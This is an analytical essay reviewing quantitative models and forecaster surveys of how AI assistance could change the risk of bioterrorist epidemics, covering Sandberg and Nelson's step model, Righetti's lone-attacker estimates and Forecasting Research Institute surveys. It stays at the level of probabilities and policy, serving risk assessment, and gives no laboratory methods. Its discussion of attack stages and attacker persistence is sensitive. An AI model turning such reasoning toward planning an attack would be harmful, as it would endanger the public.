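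### Do skilled people want to kill?

The second population resembles the one assumed in a common argument about AI and biological weapons, where the skill to cause mass deaths and the desire to do so almost never occur in the same person. If that is true, giving everyone the skill would be far more dangerous than we would expect from the share of people who already have it.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to this view. It argues that bioterrorism is rare mostly because of technological limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. The claim about motivation is hard to check because the rarity of simpler attacks is weak evidence about how many people want an epidemic.

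Al-Qaeda's two specialists fit the argument, since Rauf Ahmed was better qualified but less willing than the other. Aum Shinrikyo's chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, does not fit it, and neither does Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right about him. These cases are too few to establish how strongly skill and intent are related in the population, or even in which direction.

### Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps

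The best-known theoretical model assumes that people who are good at one part of an attack are good at every part. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the many actors with few resources pose a greater biological danger than the few with a great deal of power. In their model, an actor who intends harm must get through N independent steps to cause a biological event.

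The model rests on two main assumptions. First, actors' power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. Second, an actor's chance of getting through a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. The chance is close to zero for the weakest actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest.

Sandberg and Nelson found that a powerful actor would probably be responsible for any event that happened, even though there are many more weak actors. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

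In another invented example, a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing each step, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance. With six steps, the weak actors cause one attack on average and the strong ones about five. With five steps, the weak actors cause ten and the strong ones about six. Removing a step therefore multiplies the total by only 2.5, whereas the 1/p rule would predict a tenfold increase because about 10% of all actors pass the first step. The reason is that, as with the casual and committed plotters, most of the people whom one step stops would have failed at another.

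The steps are independent for any one actor, but they are strongly correlated across the population because more powerful actors are more likely to pass each one. The result would change if powerful actors were much less likely to want an epidemic, for instance because a government has its own population to protect.

When steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit what actors can achieve. Montague (2023) summarises Sandberg and Nelson's conclusion as weak actors posing, as a class, most of the danger. In the model this is true only when the chain of steps is short enough, and Montague points out that Sandberg and Nelson acknowledged that one much harder step might overturn it.

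Qureshi and colleagues built on this work, judging that the protein-design model ESM3 could make four of the seven steps easier. They inferred that easing several steps effectively shortens the chain. The effect depends on how much easier each step becomes, which they did not estimate. Making four steps 10% more likely to succeed would raise the overall chance by about 46% (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), whereas removing a single step that only one person in a hundred passes could raise it a hundredfold.

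### Righetti's model of lone attackers

The most detailed published quantitative model comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that an individual, or a group of up to five people without outside direction, would start an epidemic that killed more than 10,000 people.

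He multiplies six factors: the number of people with enough education and money, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who could also manage the practical side of an attack, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did. He then changes some factors to represent a hypothetical AI system that coaches people through the laboratory work and helps them plan. He defines the system as enabling an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to do the laboratory work. In their trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear gain from mid-2025 models.

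| Righetti's central estimates | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could do the laboratory work, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
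| Would try each year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

With AI, the number of people capable of an attack rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti assumes are less likely to try. His reasons are that biologists are more aware that such an attack is an option, and that people are more willing to attempt something they expect to succeed at.

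The second reason implies that AI should also increase the number of attempts, so he doubles the rate of trying among people without PhDs. Without the doubling, his central estimates give a four- or fivefold increase in the chance of an epidemic rather than a sevenfold one. If he had assumed that all three groups were equally likely to try, and that AI did not change this, the chance would have risen elevenfold, in proportion to the number of capable people. It would have risen even more if PhD biologists were the least likely to try, as the argument about skill and intent implies.

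Righetti acknowledges that his evidence on intent is thin. Past cases of people pursuing CBRN weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, and recorded attempts to kill US presidents suggest about 0.1. Surveyed experts and forecasters estimated 1 to 100 per million for PhD biologists, which he treats as an upper bound because he suspects some misread the question. Some specialists told him that the true number of Americans who set out to use the poison ricin each year was more than 30 times the public figure.

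An error that changed the estimates for all three groups by the same factor would change both percentages but not the ratio between them. The sevenfold increase is therefore more reliable than the 0.15% or the 1.05%, as long as the comparison between the groups is right.

### Persistence and ability in the model

In Righetti's model, persistence affects the share of people who could do the laboratory work. He assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, 32% would reach three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. He drew on terrorist case studies and a survey, and checked the pattern against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership.

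Forecasters in that survey thought a graduate's chance of success rose steeply with time. From their answers on persistence and success, Righetti calculates that 63% of successful graduates would have worked for at least a year, although very few graduates would last that long. A system that helps only the most persistent people would therefore reach a small group. To have a large effect, it would have to help people succeed within the first three to six months, before most give up. Righetti mentions that AI encouragement could keep people going for longer, but the model doesn't include this.

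Righetti also had to decide how strongly laboratory ability and practical ability are correlated. Several reviewers pointed out that someone who succeeds in the laboratory is probably unusually capable or determined, and so more likely to succeed at the later stage. Righetti raised that stage's pass rate to allow for this. He notes that the adjustment is right only if laboratory success comes from ability and effort rather than luck.

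The same problem affects any long procedure. If surgeons have, on average, a 3% chance of making a mistake at each of 14 steps, multiplying gives a 65% chance of making none. But a surgeon who has completed ten steps without a mistake is probably better than average, and so less likely to make one in the remaining four. Treating people as identical therefore underestimates the chance of completing every step without a mistake.

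The effects of greater ability and greater intent also multiply. In Righetti's simulations, raising graduates' laboratory success rate to about 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their rate of trying to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Doing both brings the figure above 100,000. Expected deaths are an average over many possible years, nearly all of which would have no such epidemic. An estimate that changes only ability could therefore be far too low if ability also creates intent, as it may have for Humam al-Balawi once militants gave him a bomb.

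Six specialists and five "superforecasters" (people with exceptional forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The median specialist thought that AI would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.2% to 0.6%. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which may have pulled their answers towards his. Even so, some of their 90% ranges did not overlap.

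### Models that stop short of a number

Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula, multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success. They subtract the result without AI from the result with it, then add up the differences across all types of attack. To deal with related filters, they estimate each pass rate separately for beginners, semi-skilled people, expert teams and governments. This helps, but beginners also differ from each other, so using an average within each group still causes the same problem.

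Some stages have several routes. If two independent routes have a 10% and a 20% chance of success, a plotter who can try both has a 28% chance of passing the stage (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). A model that includes only one route underestimates the risk, and blocking that route may reduce the risk less than expected.

Anterola and colleagues argue that large gains in information may hardly raise the overall chance of success while physical and practical barriers remain strong. This is true of the absolute chance, but doubling an early pass rate still doubles the expected number of attacks, however hard the later stages are. The stronger reason to expect little effect from better information is that most plotters may already have enough. In that case 1/p for that filter, the factor by which attacks would increase if it were removed entirely, is close to 1.

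They give no figure for biological attacks because sophisticated ones, unlike cybercrime, are too rare to test a model's predictions against.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, also multiply the number of attempts, their success rate and their severity, but judge only whether each will rise. They think AI-assisted planning will probably increase both attempts and success, and might increase severity. They use "highly likely" to express confidence that something will rise, not the size of the rise. They also warn that several of their pathways share a cause, the spread of AI capabilities, so adding them together could count its effect more than once.

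*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from a capable model to the release of a weapon and then to deaths, but does not assign probabilities. The map can help people find places to intervene, but without probabilities it cannot show which intervention would prevent the most attacks.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula from insurance in which total losses are the sum of a random number of events, each with a random amount of damage. A simpler formula, which multiplies the expected number of events by the average damage, gives the same average, but the insurance formula also describes the spread around it. Few governments would prepare in the same way for a hundred attacks that kill ten people each and for a 1% chance of one attack that kills 100,000, though both average 1,000 deaths.

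The simplest version of the insurance formula assumes the damage per event does not depend on the number of events. AI could break that assumption if it led some plotters to switch from guns to deadlier weapons, which would raise deaths without changing the number of attacks. Carpenter and colleagues also warn against inferring future risks only from past events. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each.

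### What forecasters expect

Researchers can also ask people directly for the final probability. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities that were then hypothetical. One was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Models have since come close to that level or passed it, judging by the virology test that Zhang and colleagues cite.

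The Forecasting Research Institute conducted the survey, and according to its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the forecasts were for 2028. These forecasts were conditional on AI reaching those capabilities by then, so the fivefold increase is not purely the effect of the models' help. A world with such AI may also have better laboratory automation and more publicity about biological weapons, and forecasters could reasonably take these into account.

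The 1.5% and Righetti's 1.05% are close, but they are estimates for different events. His covers only attacks by very small groups, and its minimum death toll is a tenth as high. The estimates are also not independent, because he used the survey's answers to help set several of his factors and recruited his five superforecasters from its participants.

The most direct forecast of how a gain in skill would affect outbreaks came after the trial by Hong and colleagues. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which novices succeeded five times as often with AI. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A doubling would follow if a quarter of the risk came from people held back by a lack of laboratory skill, and the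 other three-quarters did not change (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2). The forecasters may have reasoned differently, for example by expecting most newly skilled novices to fail at a later stage.

Most of the forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the trial's results. Superforecasters had predicted those results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. That is some reason to trust their judgement about laboratory skill, but the trial did not test anyone's judgement about how many people want to start an epidemic. The forecasts also moved closer together after people saw the results and each other's answers, which may reflect both the new evidence and people copying one another.
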